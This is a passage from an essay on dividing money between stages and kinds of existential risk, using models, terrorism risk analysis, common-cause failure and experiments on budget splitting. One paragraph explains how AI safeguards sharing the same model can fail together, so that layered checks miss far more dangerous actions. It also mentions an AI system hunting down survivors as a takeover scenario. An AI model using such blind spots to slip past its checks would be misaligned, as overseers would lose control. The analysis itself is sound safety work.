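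A second version of his model assumed that work done now attracts more work later. This reversed the ranking and made work on the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable. The individual guesses also varied enough to change the answer, but the reasoning still applies to stages. If governments will spend heavily on response in a few years anyway, a donor has less reason to fund it today than its current budget suggests, unless early money would help bring in the later money.

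### Success at one stage and the value of the others

Progress on prevention makes work on resilience less valuable in absolute terms. In the running example, halving e takes half a percentage point off p, but only a quarter of a point if someone has already halved c. The proportional reduction is one half in both cases.

The best split of a fixed budget doesn't change either, because it depends only on proportional reductions. If a free discovery halves c without changing the cost of further halvings, a funder with 120 to spend on this danger should still divide it into 60, 50 and 10.

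The right total budget, by contrast, depends on absolute gains. Gordon and Loeb's rule is to keep spending until an extra dollar prevents just one dollar of expected loss. In the manufacturer's case, a set of information worth $100 million has a 20% chance of a breach, and spending z million dollars reduces that chance to 20%/(1+z). The first million saves $10 million in expected losses, the fourth saves $1 million, and a fifth would save only about $670,000, so the company should stop at $4 million.

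Suppose society values avoiding extinction at $200 trillion, less than two years of the world's economic output. The best total budget is then about $120 billion, because at that point another billion lowers p by about 5 in a million, which is worth a billion dollars. The free discovery would reduce the best total to about $87 billion, with nothing for resilience. Although the discovery halves one stage's probability, the final risk would fall by only about a sixth, from 0.035% to 0.029%, because society would spend less on the other defences.

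That result depends heavily on the value placed on survival. If that value is ten times higher, the best total falls from about $283 billion to $224 billion after the discovery, and all three stages keep their funding. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model, partly because people facing an immense loss would want to spend more than a simple comparison of averages would justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth alongside existential risk from AI, describes cases in which a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid small risks.

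A funder should also compare the new best total with actual spending, not with the old best total. If society is spending $40 billion, a discovery that lowers the best total from $120 billion to $87 billion is no reason to cut any spending. The case for cutting is even weaker for anyone who also cares about catastrophes that don't cause extinction.

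## When changing one stage changes the others

The formula p = c·g·e holds for any risk, but halving c halves p only if g and e stay where they were. If a measure moves the three stage probabilities from c₀, g₀ and e₀ to c₁, g₁ and e₁, then

p₁/p₀ = (c₁/c₀) × (g₁/g₀) × (e₁/e₀).

Halving c makes the first ratio one half, so p halves only if the other two ratios multiply to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they did not consider interactions between the defence layers. Such interactions can make a measure much less useful than it looks, and a few can make it harmful.

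### Prevention that stops only the mild cases

Suppose that some danger has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, made up of two kinds. A mild catastrophe has an 8% chance of starting and, once started, a 1% chance of going on to extinction. A severe one has a 2% chance of starting and then a 20% chance of going on to extinction. The total risk is

p = 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0048.

Now a prevention programme removes five percentage points of the mild kind and none of the severe kind. It halves c, from 10% to 5%, but p only falls to

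0.03 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0043,

which is a reduction of about a tenth. The identity still holds, because g·e has risen from 4.8% to 8.6%. No single catastrophe has become more dangerous. Severe ones used to be a fifth of the total and are now two-fifths, so the average catastrophe is worse. (This is a different problem from an analyst's uncertainty about the numbers, since here both kinds really can happen and the programme stops only one of them.)

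A second programme might remove half of the severe cases and none of the mild ones. It would lower c only from 10% to 9%, but p would fall to 0.0028. Someone who compared the two programmes by their effect on c would choose the first, even though it removes only a quarter as much extinction risk. A reliable comparison multiplies the probability of the cases each programme removes by the chance that those cases would have led to extinction. This gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for the first programme and 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 for the second.

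In many fields, prevention probably stops mild cases more easily than severe ones. Better laboratory training, for example, will reduce careless accidents more than it will hinder a skilled group that wants to release something terrible. But prevention can also stop severe cases more easily. Telescopes find large asteroids more easily than small ones, so a programme to find and deflect asteroids would tend to deal with the deadliest first.

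The same thing can happen at the scaling stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a pathogen with a long incubation period can spread further before anyone notices the danger. They also list long incubation among the features that could let a pandemic reach everywhere people live. So a health service that gets better at containing diseases with obvious early symptoms will lower g, but a larger share of the pandemics that still happen will have a high e.

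### Attackers who choose another route

An asteroid doesn't change course because someone has built a telescope. Attackers can change their plans, and analysts of terrorism have argued for years about whether a product of probabilities can cope with that. The formula in dispute resembles the three-stage model. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write it as

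risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack (the threat), P(S | A) is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs (the vulnerability), and C is the loss from a successful attack (the consequence). C is an amount and not a probability, but the first two factors form a chain in the same way as c and g.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its three terms, and that scores based on it cannot show how best to divide money between defences. He also thought it a mistake to assign probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how they pursue their goals.

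Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, supported this with invented counterexamples. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. He carries out the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero.

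Keeping the ranking secret would solve that problem but not the next one. An attacker can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. If the attacker can't find out in advance whether B would work, it seems obvious that he will choose B and that the defender should protect B heavily. If he can find out, there is a 40% chance that he learns B would fail and tries A instead. The table gives the resulting expected deaths.

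| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (he prefers A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in every row, but the probability of each attack varies between rows because it depends on information that only the attacker will have. For a defender who can't tell which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the least bad worst case, which is to protect both targets lightly.

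In the last example, the defender has records of past attacks, in which 46% of type A attacks and 11% of type B attacks succeeded, so A looks like the weak point. The attackers know that some of their teams are elite and others ordinary, but this isn't in the records.

| | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
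| All teams | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Type B is the easier attack for both kinds of team. It looks harder only because ordinary teams made nearly all the type B attempts. If the defender strengthens defences against A and all attackers switch to B, each kind of team will succeed about twice as often as it did with A, and the overall success rate will rise from 29% to 49%.

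The example doesn't explain why elite teams had mostly chosen the harder attack. Perhaps type B costs them more, in which case fewer would switch. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how often defences backfire. But the example shows that a correct table of threat and vulnerability isn't enough to predict what a new defence will do.

### The reply from the formula's defenders

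Ezell and his co-authors had answered similar criticism before Brown and Cox wrote, after a National Research Council committee raised it in 2008. They accepted that terrorists adapt, and proposed estimating the probabilities for current defences, then estimating them again whenever the defences change. For example, analysts judged that systems for protecting airliners from shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from trying such an attack, so the new estimate of P(A) should include that effect.

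Ezell and colleagues also defended expressing probabilities as numbers. An American intelligence report of 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". One of the officials responsible later said he had meant odds of 65–35 in favour, far higher than the State Department had understood. When he asked the others who had agreed to the wording, their odds ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against. Stating explicit probabilities would at least have revealed the disagreement.

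Ezell replied to Brown and Cox's article that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had proved that methods illustrated with toy examples would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider facts that only the terrorists know. They added that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

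Re-estimating the probabilities after every change keeps the product correct if the estimates are good. But calculating the benefit of a defence then requires the new estimates as well as the original ones. Ezell and colleagues admitted that the new estimates are hard to get, since it is "next to impossible" to determine whether an adversary has noticed a new defence and adjusted to it. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break risk into parts, but judged that their product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Analysts can in principle find conditional probabilities that allow for the dependence and still multiply them, but the product has no simple way to represent feedback, in which a choice that affects one factor alters the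 others.

Cox instead calculates in two steps. For each possible defence, the defender works out the attacker's best reply, and then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm after that reply. The same method can be applied to the three-stage model. Suppose that a group could start a catastrophe by either of two routes and will take the one more likely to work. The first route has the familiar values of 20%, 10% and 50%, which give a 1% risk of extinction. The second has an 18% chance of starting a catastrophe, but that catastrophe would be harder to contain, with g at 15%.

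| Defence | Route the group takes | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Halve the chance of success by the first route | Second | 18% | 15% | 50% | 1.35% |
| Lower the first route to 15% and the second to 14% | First | 15% | 10% | 50% | 0.75% |

Halving the group's chance of success by the route it was going to use makes extinction more likely. A smaller cut in the chance of success by both routes reduces the risk by a quarter. In practice the defender will seldom know the routes this well, and a group may not switch so easily. It may lack the skills for the second route, or give up.

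People who mean no harm adapt as well. The National Research Council gives the example of flood defences, which encourage people to build on the flood plain. If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 1%, but the value of the property behind it doubles, the expected yearly loss stays the same. Any measure that makes a dangerous activity look safe could have this effect.

### Causes that several defences share

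A risk factor can weaken all three defences at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war, which might never come close to ending humanity but could damage the international cooperation that many of the defences rely on. Risk factors can also build up without any dramatic event. As countries specialise and depend more on one another for essential goods, survivors of a global catastrophe may find it harder to manage alone.

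Because the stage probabilities are multiplied together, moderate changes to all of them combine into a large change in p. If a risk factor raises each stage probability in the running example by a fifth, to 24%, 12% and 60%, then p rises from 1% to about 1.7%. A measure that lowers every stage probability by about 21% halves p. An analyst who counted its effect on only one stage would miss most of its value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether money does more good when spent on risk factors or on particular risks.

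One catastrophe can also weaken the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to Tenerife. The airport became so congested that it could not follow its normal safety measure of keeping taxiing and departing aircraft on separate routes.

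They suggest that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a global catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in extinction if nothing else goes wrong, and a 60% chance if a second one follows soon after. If the chance of a second is 10%, then

e = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%,

and more than half of that comes from the cases with two catastrophes. Guarding dangerous laboratories during a famine might then be a good way to make the famine survivable.

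Nuclear engineers deal with a related problem, which they call *common-cause failure*. A reactor has duplicate safety equipment so that a single fault can't disable it. If each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when the operators need it, and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.01%. But one flood, or one mistake that the maintenance crew makes on both pumps, can disable the pair. A simple model attributes a fixed share of each pump's failures to shared causes. If that share is 10%, the chance that both fail is

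0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108,

or about eleven times the independent figure. In terms of conditional probability, the second pump's chance of failing is 1% on an ordinary day but 10.8% given that the first has failed. An analyst who tests the second pump on an ordinary day and uses the result as the conditional probability will badly underestimate the risk.

Shared causes also change which improvements are worth making. If there were no shared causes, halving each pump's separate failures would cut the chance of losing both by three-quarters. Here it cuts that chance by only about 6%, whereas halving the shared causes cuts it by 46%. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, the shared cause was a tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly warn against keeping the plan for responding to a power cut on a computer.

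Safeguards for AI may fail together too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision-making procedures. They add that the institutions that control AI systems may also be the ones people would need to recover from a catastrophe, so a weakness in them would raise the risk at both early and late stages. They don't estimate how strongly the failures are linked, but the strength of that link greatly affects how much protection several safeguards provide together. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would let one in a thousand past all three if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all relied on the same model and shared its blind spots completely.

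### Side effects on the other layers

A measure may also help at one stage and do harm at another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention restrictions on traffic during a pandemic. These strengthen response by slowing the spread of the disease, but they might weaken resilience by also slowing research on a treatment that would stop it from being fatal. The same restrictions might also happen to hinder terrorists.

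Suppose that the restrictions halve g from 10% to 5% but raise e from 50% to 60%. The total risk falls from 1% to 0.6%, so the restrictions still help, though halving g alone would have cut the risk to 0.5%. In this case the rise in e could never outweigh the benefit, because e would have to reach 100% just to cancel it. A low e has far more room to rise, which is one more reason to protect a defence that already works well. If e had started at 5%, for example, an increase to 15% would have made the restrictions harmful.

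Some trade-offs are less visible. Holding people to account for creating dangers encourages them to be careful but also gives them a motive to hide problems, which can weaken both prevention and response. Closer coordination between countries helps them prevent wars and manage shared resources, but greater dependence on one another may help a failure spread.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term *response risk* for the harm that measures against a danger, including preventive ones, may cause. One of their examples is a proposal to mask global warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying would have to continue for as long as the warming needed masking. If a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption stopped it for long enough, temperatures would rise quickly while people were already struggling with the first disaster. In the three-stage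 model, the particles might lower the risk from climate change but raise e for nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp worry particularly about emergency powers, which governments can justify by pointing to a threat of extinction. They cite research on natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation undermines the assumption that drastic measures at least make people safer. It doesn't prove that the powers caused the extra deaths, since badly organised governments may both use more emergency powers and handle disasters poorly.

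### The case against starting from a hazard

More broadly, Cremer and Kemp complain that most writing on existential risk begins with a short list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war and asteroids, and asks whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study disasters and climate change also consider how vulnerable and exposed people are, and what the response will do. A moderate-sized volcanic eruption might be catastrophic if it cut off infrastructure that much of the world relied on, but a list of the largest eruptions would not include it.

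Cremer and Kemp think the focus on hazards also distorts policy. If researchers assume that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does, they see little point in changing the political and economic pressures that produce those technologies, or in limiting humanity's exposure to them. Cremer and Kemp reply that countries have held back technologies before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research.

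Cotton-Barratt and colleagues anticipate much of this in their 2020 paper. Response and resilience both concern what happens after a hazard has appeared, so two of the three factors in p = c·g·e already describe how vulnerable humanity is. They consider exposure at the endgame, when they ask whether a danger can reach submarine crews and isolated peoples. They write that research on extinction can't be limited to individual triggers, and they share the aim of Liu and colleagues, whose work on slow weaknesses came up earlier, to look "beyond hazards". They also doubt that dividing money between the layers of defence against specific risks is the most important task.

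The formula does not reflect those remarks. It starts from a single risk R and includes risk factors only through their effects on c, g and e. An analyst who estimates the three numbers one hazard at a time can easily forget that the same weak institutions contribute to all of them. Cremer and Kemp also go further than the 2020 paper by questioning whether anyone knows enough to separate the catastrophes that could end humanity from those that could not. They would ask how much a given event or process raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. This question is better but harder to answer. They concede that a more complex assessment takes more work, and they are sceptical of numerical estimates where so little evidence exists. A funder choosing between two proposals still has to judge which would lower the risk more.

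### Estimating the risk with and without a measure

To evaluate a measure, the analyst has to estimate the difference between p without it and p with it. The three stages can still organise the work, but they need two sets of estimates. The first set of c, g and e describes what will probably happen if nobody adopts the measure. The second describes what will happen if someone does, after attackers have changed their plans, people have moved onto the flood plain, and any side effects have reached the other layers. If there are very different kinds of catastrophe, each kind needs its own two sets.

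The alternative is to report how much one component has improved, but this may not show how much risk has changed. The National Research Council reviewed a method that scored the physical security of important sites and averaged the scores across a region. In a hypothetical example from Chicago, better protection raised the regional score from 52.48 to 68.78, which the method's users described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The reviewers could not tell whether that meant 31% fewer expected deaths, 31% less expected damage or something else. They also could not tell whether the calculation accounted for threats and consequences. They added that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the true score could have been higher before the improvements than after.

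Estimates of p are far more uncertain than that. The Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten, or even more, is common in well-established risk assessments. If p were estimated separately with and without a measure, errors that large would hide the effect of most measures. Analysts can avoid this by making both estimates under the same assumptions and changing only the measure. Suppose that p without the measure is 2% on a pessimistic view of the world and 0.2% on an optimistic one, and that the measure would lower it to 1.5% or 0.15%. An analyst who mixed the two views could conclude that the measure cuts the risk thirteenfold or multiplies it by more than seven. If the analyst uses the same view for both estimates, the measure removes a quarter of the risk in either case, and if the two views are equally likely, it lowers p by an average of 0.275 percentage points.

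## Several risks at once, where size does matter

Within a single chain, a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth most at the stage with the lowest probability. Between separate dangers the opposite is true. Suppose that humanity faces two independent risks before 2100, one with a 10% chance of causing extinction and one with a 50% chance. People survive the century only if they escape both, so the chance of survival is

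0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

Cutting the smaller risk by five percentage points raises the chance of avoiding both to 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%. The same cut to the larger risk raises it to 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5%.

This is because the same reduction in one risk saves more centuries when the other risk is smaller. Out of a thousand possible centuries, taking five percentage points off the smaller risk saves 50 from that danger, but the larger danger destroys half of those, leaving 25. Taking five points off the larger risk also saves 50, and the smaller danger destroys only five of those, leaving 45.

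For any number of independent risks r₁, r₂, …, the chance of survival is

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…,

and lowering one risk r slightly raises S at the rate S/(1 − r), which is greatest for the largest risk.

Proportional cuts favour the larger danger even more. Halving the 10% risk raises survival to 47.5%, while halving the 50% risk raises it to 67.5%. Within a chain, by contrast, halving the probability of any stage has the same effect. The largest-risk heuristic may therefore appeal to people because they more often deal with separate dangers, where it is a reasonable first guess.

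The philosopher Toby Ord discusses how risks combine in surprising ways in his book *The Precipice* (2020), mainly in Appendix D. These effects are strongest when the total risk is very high. For example, independent risks of 10% and 90% give a total risk of 91%. Eliminating the smaller risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90%. Eliminating the larger one lowers it by 81 points, to 10%, which is 81 times the benefit even though the larger risk is only nine times as likely.

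### A budget for several dangers

Elga and colleagues worked out how to split money between independent risks. Their formula resembles the one for dividing a budget between stages. In their model, s is the present chance of surviving a given risk, and a is its *addressability*, the amount that spending the whole budget on it would add to that chance. Spending a fraction v of the budget raises the chance of survival to s + a·v. Each dollar spent on a risk therefore raises the chance of surviving it by the same number of percentage points.

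They proved that the best split depends only on the ratio s/a for each risk, which they call its complacency. An extra dollar raises the logarithm of total survival in proportion to

a/(s + a·v) = 1/(s/a + v).

The money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest ratio and reach the others in turn, just as it went first to the stage with the lowest b + x.

Suppose there are three risks and a budget of $100 million.

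| Present chance of survival (s) | Gain from the whole budget (a) | Ratio s/a | Best spending | Chance of survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 0.25 | $75 million | 40% |
| 30% | 40 points | 0.75 | $25 million | 40% |
| 60% | 30 points | 2 | nothing | 60% |

The best split raises the chance of surviving all three risks from 1.8% to 9.6%. An equal split would raise it to only 7.1%, less than the 9% from spending everything on the worst risk.

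A low chance of survival can outweigh a very large difference in addressability. In an example from the paper, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% by five points, to 9%, makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the 40% by forty points, to 80%, makes it only 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

### When every risk is small

Few people think extinction is that likely. When Elga presented the study on an online forum, Vasco Grilo commented that the sample task in the paper had risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a chance of survival below one in a thousand. Grilo thought the real chance of surviving the near future was close to 100%. If no risk exceeds about 10%, every factor in the product is near 1, and the gain from several small reductions is approximately their sum. A funder should then choose the reductions that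 give the most percentage points per dollar, whichever risk they come from.

Elga agreed that the effect is modest in such cases and gave two examples. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small fixed gain at the first is worth 10% more than the same gain at the second. If the first chance is 80%, it is worth about 24% more. Elga added that Ord also points out in his appendix that the effect matters little when all the risks are close to zero.

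Reducing a 1% risk is worth almost the same as reducing a 0.1% risk by the same number of percentage points, with a difference of less than 1%. But there is more of a large risk to remove. Halving the 1% risk removes 0.5 percentage points and halving the 0.1% risk removes 0.05, so halving the larger risk is about ten times as valuable. By the superforecasters' median estimates from 2022, halving the risk of extinction from AI would remove 0.19 percentage points, more than twice as much as eliminating the risks from nuclear weapons and from natural and engineered pathogens combined.

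Whether a funder should measure risk reduction in percentage points or in proportions depends on what the money can do. Under the earlier assumption that equal effort produces equal shifts in log odds, a project of a given size removes about the same proportion of any small risk, and so about ten times as many percentage points from a risk that is ten times as large. Following Grilo's rule then leads to the same choices as preferring large risks.

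### Ord's principle of proportionality

Ord's principle of proportionality says that the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total risk, provided that the risks are equally tractable or that nobody knows which is more so. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in ten from AI that is not aligned with human values and one in a thousand from nuclear war. By his principle, about 60% of the money would go to reducing the risk from AI and about 0.6% to reducing the risk from nuclear war.

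Critics of the book objected that Ord estimates the size of the risks at length but hardly tries to estimate their tractability, although he accepts that tractability matters for setting priorities. They also found that he gives no argument for the principle. He credits it to Cotton-Barratt in an endnote, and what the critics took to be the original source contains only a conjecture that the principle is the best one.

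The law of logarithmic returns is one argument for spending more on larger risks. Under this law, the next dollar spent on a risk reduces it by an amount proportional to r/x, where r is the remaining risk and x is the money already spent on it. The best split makes r/x the same for every risk, so spending on each is proportional to r.

In this argument, though, r is the risk that remains after the spending, which may differ greatly from the initial risk. Suppose two dangers have risks of 0.9% and 0.1%, spending x on either multiplies its risk by 10/(10 + x), and the budget is 60.

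| Split | Spent on the larger | Spent on the smaller | Total risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the larger | 60 | 0 | 0.229% |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 0.250% |
| In proportion to the original risks | 54 | 6 | 0.203% |
| Best | 50 | 10 | 0.200% |

Proportionality does very well here. As the budget grows, however, the best split approaches 3 to 1, the ratio of the risks that would then remain. Keeping the original 9 to 1 split would eventually leave about a quarter more risk than the best split, and at least as much as an equal split would. Anyone applying the principle to a large programme should therefore keep revising the estimates as the risks fall.

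The condition of equal tractability is more of a problem. With logarithmic returns, a risk that is ten times as large but only a tenth as tractable deserves the same amount of money. The critics doubted that we are equally ignorant about the tractability of every risk. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and many of the remaining obstacles are specific engineering and regulatory problems. Nobody has an equally precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so the critics gave more weight to the possibility that the problem is very hard. This lowers the expected tractability of AI risk, but Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, so the difference in tractability would have to be more than a hundredfold to reverse the order of those two.

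### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people come close to the best split. In a preregistered experiment in November 2023, 783 Americans imagined running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide between three independent dangers. They knew the probability of each disaster and how much it would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three occurred. Each participant did six tasks from a set of 120 and explained each split.

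Participants split the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when all the money goes to one danger and about 1.10 when each of the three gets a third. The mean entropy was 0.83 for the best splits and 1.03 for the participants' splits. Averaging may explain some of this gap, if the researchers calculated entropy from the mean split for each task, as their wording suggests. For example, if three people each put all their money on a different danger, their mean split is perfectly even.

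A separate analysis avoids that difficulty by using individual answers. The researchers fitted a simple rule to both the participants' splits and the best splits. Under this rule, a risk gets more money if its addressability is high and less if the chance of surviving it is high. Participants gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it had in the best splits (2.39 against 2.98), but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter (0.97 against 3.63). They therefore favoured the most dangerous risks, but far too weakly.

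A second preregistered experiment, in January 2024, tested whether a better presentation would help participants split the budget, and brought the total to 2,072 participants. One group of 797 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of it happening. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which contains all the information needed to find the best split. Neither version helped. The correlation between the participants' average splits and the best ones was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.52 in both of the new groups. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

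The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to see the study repeated with policymakers. They also acknowledge that real spending usually has diminishing returns, which would make fairly even splits less of a mistake than they were in these tasks. The risks in the tasks were also often very large. For risks of 1% or less, people would lose little by ignoring the chance of survival, as long as they considered how many points each dollar bought.

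### The worst-first heuristic

Another set of experiments seems to show the opposite mistake. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, studied situations where success requires two independent events. If one has a 20% chance and the other a 40% chance, the chance of success is 8%. Raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% brings it to 14%, so a rational person should have no preference. The researchers expected people to choose the 30-point improvement because it looks bigger, but most preferred the 15-point improvement to the less likely event (the "weaker link" in the paper).

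They ran nine experiments with 3,653 participants in total. In the first, people could improve their odds in a lottery by repeatedly typing "ab". They did so in 59% of cases when this improved the weaker link and in 49% when it improved the stronger link, although the effort, the prize and the final chance of winning were practically the same. In the next experiment, improving the stronger link was worth up to four points more than an equivalent improvement to the weaker link, but people still chose it 5 to 9 percentage points less often. Telling participants the overall chance of winning reduced their preference for improving the weaker link but did not eliminate it.

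The preference for improving the weaker link did disappear in a study of 840 people when the choice was presented as one between two lotteries. Of those deciding which link to improve, 64% chose the weaker one. Those choosing between lotteries with the same probabilities that the improvements would have produced split evenly. Lewis and colleagues think that deciding what to improve makes people ask which obstacle is worst and then judge every option by its effect on that obstacle.

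In the last experiment, 67 managers read about a company that needed both sensors and navigation software to finish a part for a self-driving car. One team was "pretty unlikely" to meet the deadline and the other had about an even chance. Although the two possible improvements were equally valuable, 87% of the managers chose to help the team that was less likely to meet the deadline.

The main analyses excluded the many participants who failed checks of attention or understanding. The second experiment aimed to recruit 600 people and kept 248. Those who failed often leaned towards the stronger link instead, as if comparing only the number of percentage points. With everyone included, the preference for the weaker link remained statistically significant in seven of the nine experiments.

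### Whether the two studies conflict

Elga's participants gave too little money to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive, while Lewis and colleagues' participants focused too much on the least likely requirement. This is partly because the studies used different standards of comparison. Lewis and colleagues usually offered improvements of equal value, so any consistent preference was an error. In Elga's tasks the best split often gave most of the money to one danger, so a person could favour the worst danger and still give it too little. Feiler similarly says, in *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, an article from Tuck, the business school where he teaches, that participants are right that a percentage point is worth more at the weaker link, but use that logic "like a sledgehammer".

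The form of the answer also differed. People dividing a budget tend to give something to every option, which psychologists call naive diversification, but people choosing a single improvement can't do that. Lewis and colleagues considered whether a similar preference for balance could explain their own results, since strengthening the weaker link makes the two probabilities more equal. They thought this explanation fitted their experiments poorly but did not rule it out. If it is right, the same preference could produce both errors, with people evening out the probabilities in one task and the money in the other.

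The two teams' findings still partly conflict. The rule that Elga and colleagues fitted to their first experiment predicts that, in the 20% and 40% example with possible gains of 15 and 30 points, people would give about 62% of the money to the stronger link. This is because the participants responded much more to addressability than to the chance of survival. Lewis and colleagues, however, found that people preferred the weaker link in such cases. The calculation applies a rule for three risks to a case with two, and neither team gave the same people both kinds of task, so the cause of the difference is unknown. It would be unwise to assume that governments make one of these mistakes rather than the other.

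Lewis and colleagues suggest that policymakers who think this way may neglect threats that look less severe but are easier to reduce. They have not shown that people make the same mistake about defences in series, where one success is enough for safety, because their experiments all involved goals that required every part to succeed. They list attempts to avoid a bad outcome as a subject for future work.

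The two studies point towards the same remedy. Elga and colleagues propose showing decision-makers several complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare measures one at a time. They didn't test this, but the bias vanished in the similar task of choosing between finished lotteries. Labels alone may not be enough, since the people who were told their overall chance of winning still favoured the weaker link.

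### Defences that several risks share

Real dangers combine both structures, because each has to pass three stages and any one of them is enough for extinction. If the dangers are independent and small, the total risk is approximately

P ≈ c₁g₁e₁ + c₂g₂e₂ + …

Suppose two dangers share a resilience layer, such as a store of food that would help survivors of either. The larger is the running example, with c = 20%, g = 10% and e = 50%. The smaller has the same g and e but a c of only 2%, so its risk is 0.1%.

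| Measure | Larger risk | Smaller risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Halve c for the smaller danger | 1% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| Halve c for the larger danger | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Halve e for both | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.55% |

Preventing the larger catastrophe removes ten times as much risk as preventing the smaller one to the same degree. Improving the shared defence removes only a tenth more than that, because the larger catastrophe accounts for most of the total. Preventing the larger catastrophe could therefore be the better choice if it were even slightly easier than improving the shared defence. The shared defence has a bigger advantage when no single risk dominates. If the 1.1% came from five equal risks, halving the endgame probability for all of them would remove five times as much risk as halving the origin probability for one.

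Any measure can be assessed in this way. If it lowers the first risk by a proportion k₁, the second by k₂ and so on, the total falls by approximately

k₁p₁ + k₂p₂ + …,

where p₁ and p₂ are the complete risks from each danger. The size of each danger appears in the sum as a weight, but the size of the stage on which the measure acts does not.

A measure will seldom reduce every risk by the same proportion. Food that grows without sunlight would help much less against an AI system hunting down survivors than against dangers that darken the sky. If a measure halved the endgame probability for the smaller danger in the table but lowered it by only a tenth for the larger one, the total would fall to 0.95%, rather than the 0.55% that would result from halving both. On the superforecasters' figures, a programme that halved the endgame probability for nuclear weapons and both kinds of pathogen would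 reduce the total risk by about 0.043 percentage points. Lowering the risk from AI by about 11% would achieve the same reduction.

Losing a defence that protects against several dangers raises the risk from all of them. If the resilience layer in the example disappeared, e would rise to 100% for both dangers and the total risk would double to 2.2%. A government that closed its food reserve because one danger had receded would also lose that protection against the other.

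### Ranking hazards

When an organisation faces several risks, the size of each one matters, but so do how much each measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Organisations often ignore the last two, ranking risks by size and working down the list until the money runs out. Suppose the same sum could cut a 1% risk by a fiftieth or a 0.1% risk by half. It would remove 0.02 percentage points from the larger risk or 0.05 from the smaller, yet the list would put the larger risk first.

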